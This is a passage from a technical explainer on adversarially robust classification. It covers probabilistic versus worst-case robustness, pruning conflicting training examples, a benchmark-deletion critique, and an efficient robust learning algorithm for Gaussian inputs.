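ℓ_τ(h; x, y) = 1 if P[h(z) ≠ y] > τ, and 0 otherwise.

This loss is much easier to check than the robust loss. If h mislabels more than 1% of a ball, the chance that 459 random points from the ball all get the right label is below 1%. The classifiers in the counterexample with VC dimension 1 have zero loss under this definition, because each is wrong at a single point, which has probability zero.

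But an adversary picks the worst point in the ball, not a random one. In a linear classifier with equal weights on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, uniform random changes of up to r in each value largely cancel out, whereas an adversary can move every value in the harmful direction. The largest possible change in the score is √(3n) = 96 times the standard deviation of the random change. If a correctly classified input has a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, the classifier mislabels only about 1% of its ball. Yet an adversary can cause an error with 2.33/96 of the radius, or about r/41. At r = 8/255, this is a change of about 0.2 intensity levels in each value.

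Probabilistic robustness therefore suits random disturbances, such as sensor noise, better than deliberate attacks. Siedel and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 with random noise and found that training with a little noise slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images. This is evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness to noise, but it doesn't apply to worst-case attacks.

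### Deleting conflicting examples

Pruning leaves the loss unchanged and removes the examples that make zero robust risk impossible. For two classes, the smallest set to delete is a minimum vertex cover of the conflict graph. In the earlier six-point example, after this set is deleted, the threshold at 0.95 has zero robust loss on the remaining four inputs, but its robust risk on the original six is still 1/3.

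The classifier should therefore be tested on an unpruned test set. Deleted examples may be labelling mistakes, but they may also be genuine inputs close to the other class, and such inputs will occur again when the classifier is used.

A hypothesis class can require further deletions, because its members may be unable to fit even examples that do not conflict. Montasser uses this form of pruning to learn without realizability. The algorithm runs RERM once to find the largest subset of the sample on which some member of the class has zero robust loss, then trains a vote of classifiers on that subset. The theorem compares the resulting vote with the best member of the class on the full distribution, so the comparison still includes the remaining risk.

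On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, pruning by distance deletes nothing. Bartoldson and colleagues instead propose deleting the altered images that people find invalid. Deleting these 727 images raises their network's measured robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. This procedure favours their network because they looked for invalid images only among its errors, so every deletion removes an error. A fair benchmark would check a random sample of all altered images.

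### An efficient algorithm for Gaussian inputs

Without realizability, the general learners from 2026 still depend on RERM, which may take too long to run. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (November 2026), Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan avoid RERM by assuming that the inputs have a standard Gaussian distribution and that the adversary moves them by a Euclidean distance of at most r. Their algorithm competes with every function whose margin region has probability at most K·r at every radius r. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, K is about 0.8.

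Let opt be the lowest ordinary risk of any such function. The algorithm finds a classifier with ordinary risk at most opt + ε and a margin region of probability at most a constant times K·r. The classifier's robust risk is at most the sum of these two bounds. Even when opt = 0, this does not guarantee zero robust risk, because Gaussian inputs can fall anywhere, including close to any boundary.

An older method, polynomial regression, fits a polynomial to the labels and predicts "positive" where the polynomial is above a threshold. It can match the accuracy of the best robust function, but the resulting classifier may have a large margin region. Lange and colleagues would like to limit how much the polynomial varies within each ball, but finding its highest and lowest values in a ball is NP-hard. They therefore add an extra variable a and look for a polynomial Q(x, a) that meets three conditions:

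1. Q(x, 0) is close to the labels (written as 0 and 1) on average.
2. Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) is at most of order K·r on average.
3. The length of the gradient of Q in x is at most its derivative in a.

The third condition makes Q(x, r) an upper bound on the polynomial throughout the ball. Suppose we start at (x, r) and move x to a point z in the ball while lowering a by the distance travelled. Moving x raises Q by at most as much as lowering a reduces it, so Q cannot increase. Lowering a the rest of the way to 0 cannot raise Q either, so Q(z, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). The same argument gives Q(z, 0) ≥ Q(x, −r).

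The algorithm then draws a threshold at random between 0 and 1. The adversary can change the label of x only if the threshold falls between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r). By the second condition, this happens with average probability at most of order K·r. The three conditions are convex, so searching for Q is more efficient than searching directly over the ball. The full algorithm enforces the third condition only approximately and smooths Q to compensate.

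Lange and Vasilyan's 2025 algorithm competes only with linear classifiers. The new one also covers balls, intersections of half-spaces and convex sets, with different values of K. When K·r is at most of order ε, the new algorithm's running time is about n^(K²/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial in n for fixed K and ε, but with n = 3,072, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 10^349 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. A known lower bound for statistical query algorithms nearly matches this exponent even when the output need not be robust, so most of the running time comes from learning without realizability rather than from robustness.
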